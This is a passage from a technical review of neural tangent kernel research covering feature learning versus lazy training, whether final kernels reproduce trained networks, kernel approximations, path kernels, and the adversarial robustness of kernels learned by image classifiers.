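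The task also matters, because an untrained kernel can be informative about one labelling of a dataset and nearly useless for another. Arora and colleagues found that the labels of two MNIST digits lay mostly along the leading eigenvectors of a fixed kernel. Two digits have different shapes, whereas the odd digits have no common shape that sets them apart from the even ones.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (October 2026) extends these findings from images to chemistry. It describes a network that uses only a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which the material becomes superconducting. The network's mean error was 2.11 K. Kernel ridge regression had a mean error of 2.24 K with the trained kernel and 21.7 K with the untrained one.

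The last figure probably overstates the benefit of training. The network's average prediction was 17.5 K, so if all the averages cover the same materials, the true average cannot be much above 19.6 K. In that case, predicting 0 K for every material would have been more accurate than using the untrained kernel. This suggests that the regression itself worked badly, perhaps because the ridge penalty did not suit that kernel.

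Distances in the untrained kernel largely followed composition, but the trained kernel placed CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂, which shares no elements with it but has similar electronic behaviour. The training labels did not include that behaviour. Materials that were almost identical under the trained kernel could still differ by about 20 K in transition temperature, so the kernel was not simply a copy of the labels.

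### Scaling decides whether the kernel freezes

Paccolat and colleagues used a network with 10,000 neurons in their simple model, and its kernel still changed greatly during training because they had multiplied the network's output by a very small constant. A large width alone therefore does not keep the kernel fixed. Chizat and colleagues had already argued that lazy training, in which the kernel barely changes, results from an implicit choice of scale.

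Yang and Hu (2020) proved a general version of this in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They considered every way of scaling each layer's weight multiplier, the size of the initial weights, and the learning rate as powers of the width. Some choices make the outputs diverge, and others prevent the network from learning at all. For each remaining choice, in the infinite-width limit, either the activations in the last hidden layer change during training, which is called feature learning, or training follows a fixed kernel, but never both.

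In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used. It also stays fixed under the standard scaling in common software, because the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Finite networks with standard scaling can still learn features.

Yang and Hu proposed a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization, that lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. In a network of width m, the output weights start smaller than usual by a factor of √m, and the learning rate no longer has to shrink as the network widens. With one hidden layer, this is equivalent to dividing the output by m instead of √m, so each neuron's weights have to move far enough to change which inputs it responds to.

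They tested the feature-learning limit on Word2Vec, a method that assigns each word a list of numbers so that related words get similar lists. The fixed-kernel limit gave essentially random lists, while the feature-learning limit separated American cities from states. The feature-learning limit also answered word analogies better than the fixed kernel or any finite network they tried. Under this scaling, finite networks came closer to the feature-learning limit as they grew wider.

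The training method can matter as much as the scaling. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained the same two-layer network of 1,500 neurons on 2,000 artificial examples in several ways. These included stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight.

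| Method | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed initial kernel | none | 0.32 |
| Gradient descent | 5 | 0.36 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.24 |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.21 |

In the two runs that did worse than the fixed kernel, the distribution of the kernel's eigenvalues hardly changed. With a learning rate of 22, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, and its eigenvector aligned with the function that generated the labels. A network's architecture and width are therefore not enough to tell whether its initial eigenvectors still matter after training.

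### Can a fixed kernel learn features?

The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that fixed-kernel models miss feature learning, an essential part of deep learning. Individual neurons barely change during training in the kernel limit, so a neuron that detects cars would have to be present at random initialization, which is very unlikely. The post concludes that such models also can't explain transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related task from little data.

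A critic replied in the comments that features may be combinations of many neurons, and that some combinations do change in the limit. The post's author agreed but argued that this produces minimal transfer. For example, if two tasks both involve eyes, training on the first helps with the second only if eyes indicate the same label in both, and hurts if the labels are reversed.

In the four-picture example, a fixed-kernel model that has learned the indoor–outdoor labels starts the reversed task with every answer wrong, and its kernel is no better suited to the task than before. A network whose training raised the eigenvalue of the indoor–outdoor pattern from 0.2 to 3 also starts with every answer wrong, but it corrects them 15 times as fast because a pattern and its reverse have the same eigenvalue.

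Fixed kernels are still useful as a baseline, because any accuracy they reach does not require feature learning. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional kernel that Arora and colleagues computed came within five or six percentage points of the matching network's accuracy. For kernels taken from finite networks at initialisation, a comment under the post cites gaps of 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet. Widening the networks narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

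The gap in error between a network and its kernel at one dataset size can be misleading, because networks often improve faster with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found realistic settings in which finite networks improved faster than both their infinite-width and their initial empirical kernels. When classifying digits as odd or even, Paccolat and colleagues found that error fell with the number of training examples, p, roughly as p^(−0.3) for the initial kernel and p^(−0.5) for the network. At these rates, 100 times as much data would make the kernel's error about 4 times smaller and the network's 10 times smaller.

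Finite networks do not always outperform the corresponding kernels, although Shan and Bordelon (2021) state that they consistently do. Paccolat and colleagues cite earlier image tests in which feature learning helped convolutional networks but not fully connected ones trained by plain gradient descent.

The average gradient outer product is the basis of a rival account of what networks learn. It is the average over the data of the matrix (∇ₓf)(∇ₓf)ᵀ, where ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input rather than the weights. Its leading eigenvectors are directions in the input, such as combinations of pixels, that strongly affect the output, whereas NTK eigenvectors are patterns across data points. The Neural Feature Ansatz, a conjecture by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, states that a trained layer's WᵀW is proportional to a power of this matrix, computed for the layer's own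 inputs. Their Recursive Feature Machine applies the idea without a network. It repeatedly fits a kernel, computes the matrix and uses it to rescale the inputs. *FACT*, by Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, reports that average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was 83.71% with a fixed kernel and 85.10% with this method. It also constructs cases in which the conjecture is provably false, and derives an alternative formula that holds whenever training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has converged.

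Recent work has also found that a fixed kernel is sufficient for in-context learning, a task that people often associate with learned features. The model must infer a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied a simple version in which each input contains several example pairs from a linear function and a final point whose value the model must predict. In one experiment, the training data came from only 16 linear functions.

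As the amount of training data grew, kernel regression first learned the average of the 16 functions. It then came close to fitting a new line to the examples in each input, which also works for functions outside the training data. With still more data, the theory predicts that it memorises the 16 functions and gets worse on new ones. This order follows from the eigenvalues, because the polynomials in the general solution are simpler and have larger eigenvalues than those needed for memorising.

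Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models. The kernel theory predicted which statistics of the training functions the transformers would use to memorise them, and removing those statistics substantially delayed memorisation. This shows that in-context learning of linear functions does not require a changing kernel, although the transformers' kernels may still have changed during training. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes the task more efficient.

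## Whether the final kernel reproduces the trained network

According to the empirical NTK hypothesis, the kernel at the end of training is enough to rebuild the trained network's predictions. Let f_T be the trained network, Θ_T its empirical NTK at the end of training, X the training inputs and y their labels. The hypothesis is that

f_T(x) ≈ Θ_T(x, X) Θ_T(X, X)⁻¹ y

for new inputs x as well as training inputs. Many tests add a ridge penalty or use another kernel classifier in place of regression.

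If the hypothesis holds, the right-hand side splits into one kernel feature per eigenvector, and the features that contribute most are parts of a model that predicts what the network does. If it fails, an eigenvector may still correlate with something the network represents, but it belongs to a model of some other function. Lin uses the hypothesis only as motivation and compares eigenvectors with features chosen in advance, so the experiments could succeed even where kernel regression fails to match the network.

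Linearising a network around its final weights gives f(x; w_T) + ∇f(x; w_T) · (w − w_T), which trivially equals the trained network at w = w_T, whatever the kernel is. Vyas and colleagues therefore drop f(x; w_T) when they test final kernels, so that the kernel has to produce the whole prediction.

### When the match is exact

For some networks, a short derivation shows that the final kernel reproduces the network exactly. In a ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. Differentiating with respect to c, at c = 1, gives

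w · ∇f(x; w) = L f(x; w)

Suppose that training minimises the squared loss plus weight decay, a penalty of ½ρ|w|², and stops where the total gradient is zero. At that point

ρw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ; w)

Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x; w) turns the left side into ρL f(x) and the right side into a sum of kernel values:

ρL f(x) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) Θ_T(x, xᵢ)

Solving this for the outputs on the training inputs gives

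f(x) = Θ_T(x, X) (Θ_T(X, X) + ρL I)⁻¹ y

This is kernel ridge regression with the final kernel and a ridge penalty of ρL.

The two-weight network f(x) = abx follows the same scaling rule, with L = 2. If it is trained on the single input x = 1 with label 3 and ρ = 1, both weights can settle at √2. The output is then 2, and the kernel value is a² + b² = 4. The ridge penalty is 2, so kernel regression predicts 4/(4 + 2) × 3 = 2, the same as the network's output.

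The kernel may have changed by any amount during training, so the match does not require lazy training. But constant terms, normalisation layers and skip connections generally break the scaling rule, and training seldom stops exactly where the gradient is zero. With cross-entropy loss, the output is still a weighted sum of final-kernel similarities, but regression on the labels would give different weights.

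Other arguments reach similar conclusions under different assumptions. One is silent alignment, which Atanasov and colleagues proved for small initial weights and whitened data. *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) cites another result, that under certain conditions a network trained to convergence is equivalent to a hard-margin support vector machine with the final kernel. This kind of kernel classifier separates the training classes by the widest possible margin.

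Regression with the final kernel can match the trained network perfectly without showing how the network computes its output. If the final kernel were f_T(x) f_T(x′), its only eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue would be the network's own output, and regression would reproduce any network that fits its labels. Canatar and Pehlevan point out in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a kernel of this form, built from the target function, is the best one for learning that target from few examples.

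In real networks, training moves the kernel toward the target function. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images to predict the 500th eigenfunction of its own initial kernel. The kernel's alignment with that function grew much more than its alignment with any of the other first 1,000 eigenfunctions, whose relative alignments changed little. The leading eigenvector of a trained kernel may therefore be mostly the target function. If so, any features that the network combines to compute the target would have to appear in later eigenvectors.

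### Recent tests in physics

The superconductor network is the best recent example of a close match in accuracy. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* reports nearly equal mean errors for the network and its final kernel. Their root-mean-square errors, which penalise large mistakes more heavily, are also close, at 7.20 K for the network and 7.61 K for the kernel.

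But all these figures compare a model with measured temperatures, not with the other model. If both sets of errors cover the same materials, the root-mean-square difference between the models' predictions could be anywhere from 0.4 K to 14.8 K. It would be about 10.5 K if the errors were unrelated, but models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the true difference is probably smaller.

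The same paper reports that two coordinates capture 92% of the variation in this kernel's distances between materials, and three capture 95.3%. These figures describe only the kernel. Regression on those coordinates alone would show whether the predictions also depend on so few directions.

In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (November 2026), Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali compared kernels from three points in training. Their network estimates how the momentum carried by up quarks in a proton differs from that carried by down quarks. They generated 248 artificial measurements from a known function so they could check each estimate against that function.

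The initial kernel's estimate was much too low and missed the function's peak. Most of the improvement came in the first 100 epochs, and the kernel after 5,000 epochs was only slightly better where there were data. The paper concludes that the trained kernel captures "part, but not all" of the network's behaviour.

Their method starts from the network's output at the chosen epoch and uses the kernel only to correct it. Part of the agreement at epoch 5,000 therefore comes from that starting output, and the improvement since epoch 0 reflects both a better kernel and a better starting point. They also used a single network, although the kernel depends on the random initial weights. The failure of the initial kernel is more informative, because its starting point contained nothing learned from the data.

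### Image classifiers

Vyas and colleagues tested final kernels on a large set of realistic synthetic images of dogs and horses. They trained a convolutional network on n images, extracted its final kernel and fitted the kernel to the same n images. The kernel's accuracy was very close to the network's over a range of n. Fitting the kernel to n new images gave similar results, so its accuracy did not depend on reusing the network's training images.

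The match broke down when one final kernel was kept and given more data. The test error is described as falling in proportion to n^(−β), where a larger β means faster improvement.

| Model | Exponent β | Reduction in error from 10 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 51% |
| Initial kernel, infinite width | 0.213 | 39% |
| Initial kernel, finite width | 0.185 | 35% |
| Kernel after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | 21% |
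| Kernel after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | 20% |

The trained kernels have the smallest exponents partly because thousands of labelled images have already shaped them. They can be accurate when fitted to only a few images, which leaves less room for improvement. The kernel of the network trained on 64,000 images was more accurate than that of the network trained on 16,000. When Vyas and colleagues always fitted the kernel to 500 images, its accuracy kept rising as they increased the network's training set to about a million.

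The kernel therefore still gains information from new data. The hypothesis can hold for each training run separately, but a kernel from one run does not describe a network trained on more data, and its eigenvectors may not either.

Long tracked how the match between kernel and network changed during training. The tasks were to separate 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s in MNIST, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Most of the networks had about 100,000 weights. Long trained each network for up to 200 epochs, fitted a hard-margin support vector machine with its kernel at several points, and averaged the results over ten runs. The final kernel was much better than the initial one for fully connected networks on MNIST and for a convolutional network on cats and dogs. The initial kernel was already good for the convolutional network on MNIST.

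For much of training, the kernel classifier was considerably more accurate than the network the kernel was computed from, and the network reached similar accuracy only near the end. A kernel taken partway through training can therefore contain useful features that the network does not yet fully use, so accurate kernel predictions do not prove that the network makes the same predictions.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues provide a more demanding test because their network generalises badly, whereas two accurate models may agree simply because both are right. They labelled CIFAR-10 images by the sign of the 400th eigenfunction of the initial kernel and trained a residual network on these labels. They then fitted two linear models, one using the gradients at initialisation and one using the gradients at the end of training. The model with the final gradients learned faster, but its test accuracy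 was about as low as the network's and much lower than that of the model with the initial gradients. The final kernel reproduced a failure that the initial kernel avoided, which suggests that the change in the kernel caused the failure.

The initial kernel did predict which tasks would be relatively hard for the networks, but it did not reproduce their accuracy. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained several architectures on eigenfunctions with progressively smaller eigenvalues, the accuracy of both the networks and their linearised versions fell. The linearised versions did better on these tasks, and the networks did better on a set of tasks with linear class boundaries, but roughly the same tasks were hard for both.

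### The kernel before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes a network trained on a large dataset and continues training it on a smaller task. The kernel at the start of fine-tuning is therefore the final kernel for the large dataset and the initial kernel for the smaller task. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) compares this kernel, taken from residual networks trained on ImageNet, with full fine-tuning and with linear regression on the activations of the last hidden layer.

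| Task | Test error, fine-tuned network | Test error, kernel regression | Test error, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

The kernel before fine-tuning closes between 66% and 83% of the gap between the last-layer model and the fine-tuned network. Much of what fine-tuning achieves is therefore possible without changing the kernel, though the kernel's error on Food-101 is six percentage points higher than the fine-tuned network's. These results do not test the hypothesis, because that would require the kernel after fine-tuning.

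Wei and colleagues also found why kernels from pretrained networks generalise better than kernels from untrained ones. The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels decay less favourably, but the labels lie more along the leading eigenvectors, and this outweighs the worse decay. Ranking the two kernels by eigenvalues alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

### Cheaper kernels and what they cost

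To compute the full kernel for N inputs and C classes, researchers first compute the gradient of every logit on every input. This gives NC gradients with P entries each, where P is the number of weights. They then take the inner product of every pair of gradients, which requires about N²C²P multiplications. Because this number grows with the square of both N and C, researchers usually use an approximation.

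The sum-of-logits kernel of Mohamadi and colleagues needs only one gradient per input. For each pair of inputs, the kernel's value is divided by C, the number of logits, and multiplied by the identity matrix to approximate the full C × C table. The trace kernel needs all NC gradients, one per logit for each of the N inputs, but takes dot products only between gradients of the same logit.

Random projection shortens each gradient from P numbers to k by multiplying it by a random matrix with k rows and P columns. With suitable scaling, the inner products stay nearly the same, with typical errors of about 1/√k for gradients of length 1. Engel and colleagues use k = 10,240, so the typical error is about 0.01.

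The last column of the table gives the approximate number of multiplications for 50,000 images, ten classes and a network with 11 million weights.

| Kernel | Gradients | Multiplications | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | NC | N²C²P | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Trace | NC | N²CP | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sum of logits | N | N²P | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Trace, projected | NC | CN²k + CNkP | 5.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sum of logits, projected | N | N²k + NkP | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

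Projection reduces the computation only by a factor of about five here, because multiplying the gradients by the random matrix also takes a lot of computation. The reduction is roughly N/k, so projection makes the calculation faster only when the dataset is larger than k. It reduces memory use much more. At four bytes per number, the 50,000 summed gradients take 2.2 terabytes before projection and about 2 gigabytes after it.

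These shortcuts affect output predictions less than they affect the study of individual eigenvectors. A projected sum-of-logits kernel has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, so in the example it loses at least 39,760 of the 50,000 eigenvectors. It should preserve the leading ones, but it may lose useful features with small eigenvalues, such as many of the noise-like features in image kernels.

The sum-of-logits kernel has a different weakness in trained classifiers. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the sum of the logits is the one combination that does not affect cross-entropy loss. The theorem that justifies the approximation does not cover a kernel at the end of training, because it applies only to wide networks at random initialisation, where the choice of combination hardly matters. Wei and colleagues had a similar justification for using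 the kernel of a single logit, but it does not cover this case either, because it depends on their having replaced the pretrained output layer with a random one.

The substitute that takes the least compute is the conjugate kernel, the inner product of the activations in the last hidden layer. Long found that it approximated the final kernel well for convolutional networks on MNIST but not for fully connected ones. In the fine-tuning experiments, regression on the last layer performed much worse than regression with the NTK.

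### From accuracy to individual predictions

Most of these studies judge a kernel by its test accuracy. According to Engel and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues also showed that the approximation they developed reached the trained network's accuracy. But the hypothesis concerns f_T(x) for each x, so testing it requires comparing the models' outputs on each input.

Engel and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted their surrogate to the training labels rather than the network's outputs, so any agreement with the network has to come from the kernel and the labels. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) also applies kernels to fine-tuned language models.

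With the trace kernel, Kendall's τ between the two models' rankings of the test inputs was at least 0.7 in every experiment. Kendall's τ is the share of input pairs that the models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there were no ties, the models agreed on the order of at least 85% of pairs.

This is the best evidence here that final kernels track individual predictions, but the surrogate and the network could still differ greatly. Even when τ is 1, their probabilities can differ, as long as they rise and fall together. For BERT, Engel and colleagues had to fit a separate curve to convert the surrogate's probabilities into the network's. The measure also covers only the correct class, so it does not show whether both models choose the same wrong answer. Engel and colleagues therefore also report how often the two models misclassify the same input in the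 same way.

A τ of 0.7 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Some images are easier than others for almost any classifier, so even unrelated classifiers rank images similarly. Training a second network from different random weights and computing its τ with the first would show how much agreement comes from the task alone. If the surrogate agreed with the first network no better than the second network did, it would provide little information specific to the first network.

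### Same outputs, different computation

Two small networks show how models can agree on every output and still compute it differently. Their inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and their output should be 1 if the inputs differ:

A(p, q) = max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p)

B(p, q) = max(0, p + q) − 2 max(0, p + q − 1)

| Input (p, q) | Output of A | Output of B | A without its second neuron | B without its second neuron |
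|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Network A checks which input is larger, while network B counts the ones and corrects the total when there are two. Comparing their outputs on these four inputs cannot distinguish them, but switching off a neuron does.

Kernel features have a related problem, because networks that compute the same function can have different kernels. Consider f(p, q) = abp + cdq, where p and q can now be any numbers. One network has weights a = 4, b = 1, c = 2, d = 2, and another has a = 2, b = 2, c = 4, d = 1. Both output 4p + 4q for every input. Their kernels are 17pp′ + 8qq′ and 8pp′ + 17qq′.

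If both networks are trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the label 4, kernel regression with either kernel predicts 4p + 4q, so the hypothesis holds exactly for both. Yet the leading kernel feature depends only on p in the first network and only on q in the second. The order of the eigenvectors reflects how each network divides a product between two weights, and this division has no effect on the network's outputs. Confirming the hypothesis therefore does not show that the leading feature matters more to the network than the next one.

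### The path kernel

The final kernel also describes only the last moment of training. Integrating the equation for the rate at which the outputs change, which holds at any width, gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ (yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)) Θ_t(x, xᵢ) dt

where Θ_t is the kernel at time t and the integral runs over the whole of training. This is exact for gradient flow with the squared loss and approximate for gradient descent with small steps.

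Domingos (2020) used this identity to describe trained networks as kernel machines. The path kernel is the tangent kernel integrated over training, ∫ Θ_t(x, x′) dt, and the trained network's output is its initial output plus a weighted sum of path-kernel values. The weight on training example i is the average of its error during training, weighted by Θ_t(x, xᵢ). This average depends on x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same weights for every input. The eigenvectors of the path kernel therefore do not decompose the network's prediction as those of a fixed kernel do.

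Errors are largest early in training, so early kernels generally contribute most to the integral, and the final kernel contributes almost nothing once the network fits its labels. The final kernel can therefore omit similarities between inputs that affected the trained network's outputs. For example, suppose there is one training input, x₁, with label 1, and every output starts at zero. In the first phase of training, x₁ and a new input x are identical under the kernel, with all kernel values equal to 1. In the second phase, the kernel value between them is 0, while each input still has a value of 1 with itself.

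| | Output on x₁ | Output on x |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 |
| End of first phase | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| End of second phase | 1 | 0.8 |
| Kernel regression with the final kernel | 1 | 0 |

The trained network outputs 0.8 for x because of a similarity that its final kernel no longer contains, so an analysis of the final eigenvectors would miss the reason for this prediction.

The final kernel can still work well if it settles before the network has done most of its learning. Long's results fit this account, because the kernels improved mainly in the first few epochs and the networks took much longer to catch up. Vyas and colleagues dispute that the kernel settles early. They found that its test error kept falling after about the first half-epoch, at a steady rate when plotted against training time on logarithmic scales.

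Weight decay also reduces the influence of early kernels. Under gradient flow with a penalty of ½ρ|w|², a change that the data make to the weights at time t is multiplied by e^(−ρ(T − t)) by the end of training at time T. With ρ = 0.01, a change made 100 time units before the end keeps 37% of its size, and one made 500 units before keeps less than 1%. After enough training, only recent gradients matter, which is why the final kernel can reproduce the network exactly in the derivation above.

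Researchers could look for early contributions by saving the weights at many points in training and adding up the terms of the integral for each test input. If this sum matched the network's prediction for an input but final-kernel regression did not, that prediction would depend on features that the kernel has since lost.

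## What the kernels of trained image networks contain

A final kernel can contain features that the network's output hardly depends on. For example, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) found in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* that even when adversarial attacks fool an image classifier almost every time, its final kernel can support a much more robust classifier.

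### Separating the kernel from the output

Loo and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two stages. They first trained it for up to 100 epochs with either ordinary images or adversarial training, letting the kernel change. They then froze the kernel and trained for another 100 epochs on ordinary images only. They also froze the running averages in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, because changes in them would have altered the kernel.

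They ran the second stage in two ways. If w_t are the weights at the end of the first stage, the two models are

linearised: f(x; w_t) + ∇f(x; w_t) · (w − w_t)

centred: ∇f(x; w_t) · (w − w_t)

The linearised model starts with everything the network has already learned, while the centred model starts with an output of zero for every image. The first stage can therefore affect the centred model only through the kernel, so if a centred classifier trained on ordinary images is robust, its robustness must come from the kernel.

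Loo and colleagues measured robustness with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an image in many small steps along the gradient of the loss and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value (4/255 in the main experiments). Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack.

### A robust kernel from a fragile network

After 100 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the network had almost no robust accuracy. The centred classifier built on its final kernel had 41.4% robust accuracy, although neither the network nor the classifier was trained on adversarial examples. The classifier's robust accuracy was 14.2% on CIFAR-100, and 32.3% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

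The table gives CIFAR-10 results for centred classifiers at 4/255, including some that Loo and colleagues trained adversarially in the second stage.

| Frozen kernel | Second stage | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Ordinary | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| After ordinary training | Ordinary | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| After adversarial training | Ordinary | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| Initial | Adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
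| After ordinary training | Adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| After adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |

The initial kernel gave no useful robustness, so the robust features appeared during training. The adversarially trained network itself had a robust accuracy of 51.8%, slightly less than that of the centred classifier that used the network's kernel and was trained on only ordinary images in the second stage.

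The ordinary network is fragile even though its kernel becomes robust, because this happens too late in training to affect the output much. The network's output adds up contributions from the kernels at every moment of training, as the path kernel makes explicit, and centred classifiers built on the early kernels had little robustness. Loo and colleagues also measured how much the second stage changed the linearised model's output, relative to its starting output. The change was largest when they froze the kernel at about epoch 10 to 15, and very small from about epoch 30, because by then the network had fitted nearly all its training data.

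Loo and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between models, and the results fit this account. They made adversarial examples for each second-stage classifier and tried them on the fully trained network. Examples made for linearised classifiers worked about as well as those made for networks at the same point in training, but those made for centred classifiers were much less effective. After ordinary training, the network's weaknesses resembled those of some earlier kernels more than those of the final one.

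Adversarial examples made with the initial kernel did not fool the trained networks at all. Tsilivis and Kempe's earlier attacks, which used the infinite-width kernel, succeeded against lazy networks, whose kernels barely change during training, whereas the kernel of ResNet-18 changed greatly.

### How solid is the 41%?

The figure is an average over three runs with a reported spread of 9.75 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100 and with larger perturbations, which makes it more likely to be real.

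A more serious problem is that the attack may be too weak. Loo and colleagues note that it was designed to fool ordinary networks and that nobody has shown it to be reliable against linearised or centred ones. If its gradient steps miss the worst perturbations, the classifier appears more robust than it is. The 76.2% in the table is suspicious because one would expect adversarial training to produce the kernel with the most robust features, yet the kernel from ordinary training did better by almost 19 percentage points. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suggest that it may help to learn the broad structure of the classes first and fine local structure later, or that adversarial training may be more stable when the kernel cannot change. One could test the attack by trying perturbations made for other models. If those fooled the centred classifiers more often than perturbations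 made for those classifiers did, the reported robust accuracy would be too high.

Incomplete training is another possible explanation. A centred classifier starts from zero and learns the terms with large eigenvalues first, so after 100 epochs it may not have learned many of the fragile later ones. How closely a classifier fits its training data does affect robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Hao and Zhang showed overfitting can make the error under attack grow without limit. But the same 100 epochs with the initial kernel gave no robustness, so short training cannot be the only cause. Measuring robust accuracy throughout a much longer second stage would show how much short training contributes.

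In a further experiment, a very small change in the kernel accompanied a large loss of robustness. Loo and colleagues took a network after ten epochs of adversarial training, when its robust accuracy was 48.7%, and continued training it on ordinary images. With the kernel frozen, centred training raised robust accuracy to 62.1%. They then subtracted the network's starting output, as in centred training, but used ordinary gradient descent with a low learning rate, which let the kernel change. It changed by a kernel distance of only 0.014, and robust accuracy fell to 45.0%. Kernel distance depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues, so it may miss changes that matter for robustness. Also, only the frozen-kernel classifier is linear in its weights, which could affect how well the attack works.

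### Readable and unreadable eigenvectors

Loo and colleagues also visualized the top four eigenvectors of the kernel for the network's "dog" score, computed on 500 training images. Each eigenvector corresponds to a direction in weight space. For each direction, they searched for one image whose output gradient aligned with it as closely as possible and another whose gradient pointed the opposite way.

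At initialisation, the resulting images looked like pure noise. After ordinary training, they seemed to show some object edges but were still mostly unreadable. After adversarial training, they clearly resembled different CIFAR-10 classes. Eigenvectors for the other class scores looked very similar.

Yet the leading features of fixed kernels, which involve no training at all, were partly readable when Tsilivis and Kempe drew them. The two studies differ in several ways:

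| | Tsilivis and Kempe | Loo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Infinite width | Finite network, before and after training |
| Architecture | Up to five fully connected layers, or up to two convolutional ones | ResNet-18 |
| Images | 10,000 cars and planes | 500 images from ten classes |
| Picture | Gradient of the feature on one photograph | Image found by a search |

The drawing method probably explains part of the difference in readability. The infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs, x and x′, and their inner product, so its gradient with respect to x is a mix of x and x′. The gradient of a kernel feature is therefore a blend of the training photographs and the photograph it is drawn for. A leading eigenvector gives similar weights to similar photographs, so their shared colours and shapes remain in the blend. A later one may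 subtract similar photographs from each other, which leaves mostly fine detail. A search over all possible images isn't limited to blends of photographs, so it can end at any pixel pattern that changes the network's gradient in the desired direction.

The kernel itself may matter too, because in a finite network the gradient of a kernel feature also contains the random initial weights, which look like noise. In a two-layer network, these weights average out only if the width is much larger than the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

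The effect of architecture is harder to judge because the seven fixed kernels, which gave similar pictures, were all much shallower than ResNet-18. Lim and colleagues applied Tsilivis and Kempe's method to a small convolutional network and again found that the leading features picked out visible parts of the image, such as the background behind a bird. This shows that the method gives readable pictures on other datasets, but not whether it would do so for a deep network. One could separate the explanations by using the gradient method to draw the initial kernel of ResNet-18 and the search to draw a fixed infinite-width kernel.

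These differences cannot explain the contrast within Loo and colleagues' own pictures, because only the training changed between them. Training can also affect readability in other models. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) computes eigenvectors directly from the weights of a digit classifier rather than from the NTK, and can draw them without a photograph or a search. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors were concentrated on a few outlying pixels. Adding random noise to the training images made them easier to interpret.

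The effect of adversarial training is less clear. Researchers already knew that changing an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a class makes the image look like that class. Loo and colleagues drew the kernel's eigenvectors to find out whether this resemblance comes from the kernel's features or from the classifier fitted on top of them, and they conclude that it comes from the features. But training also moves the leading eigenvectors towards the labels, so a picture of an eigenvector may largely show a class score. Drawing only the part of each eigenvector that does not lie along the labels would separate the effect of the features from that of the classifier.

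The evidence is also limited to four eigenvectors per kernel, judged by eye. Lin describes earlier pictures of kernel eigenvectors in small image models as the work closest to Lin's own, but avoids relying on visual judgment by comparing eigenvectors with properties specified in advance.

### How adversarial training moves the kernel

Selecting robust features from a fixed kernel was not enough to classify ten digits robustly, so Tsilivis and Kempe studied what adversarial training does. They trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a smaller one on MNIST for 200 epochs, with and without adversarial training, and tracked the empirical NTK on one fixed batch of images.

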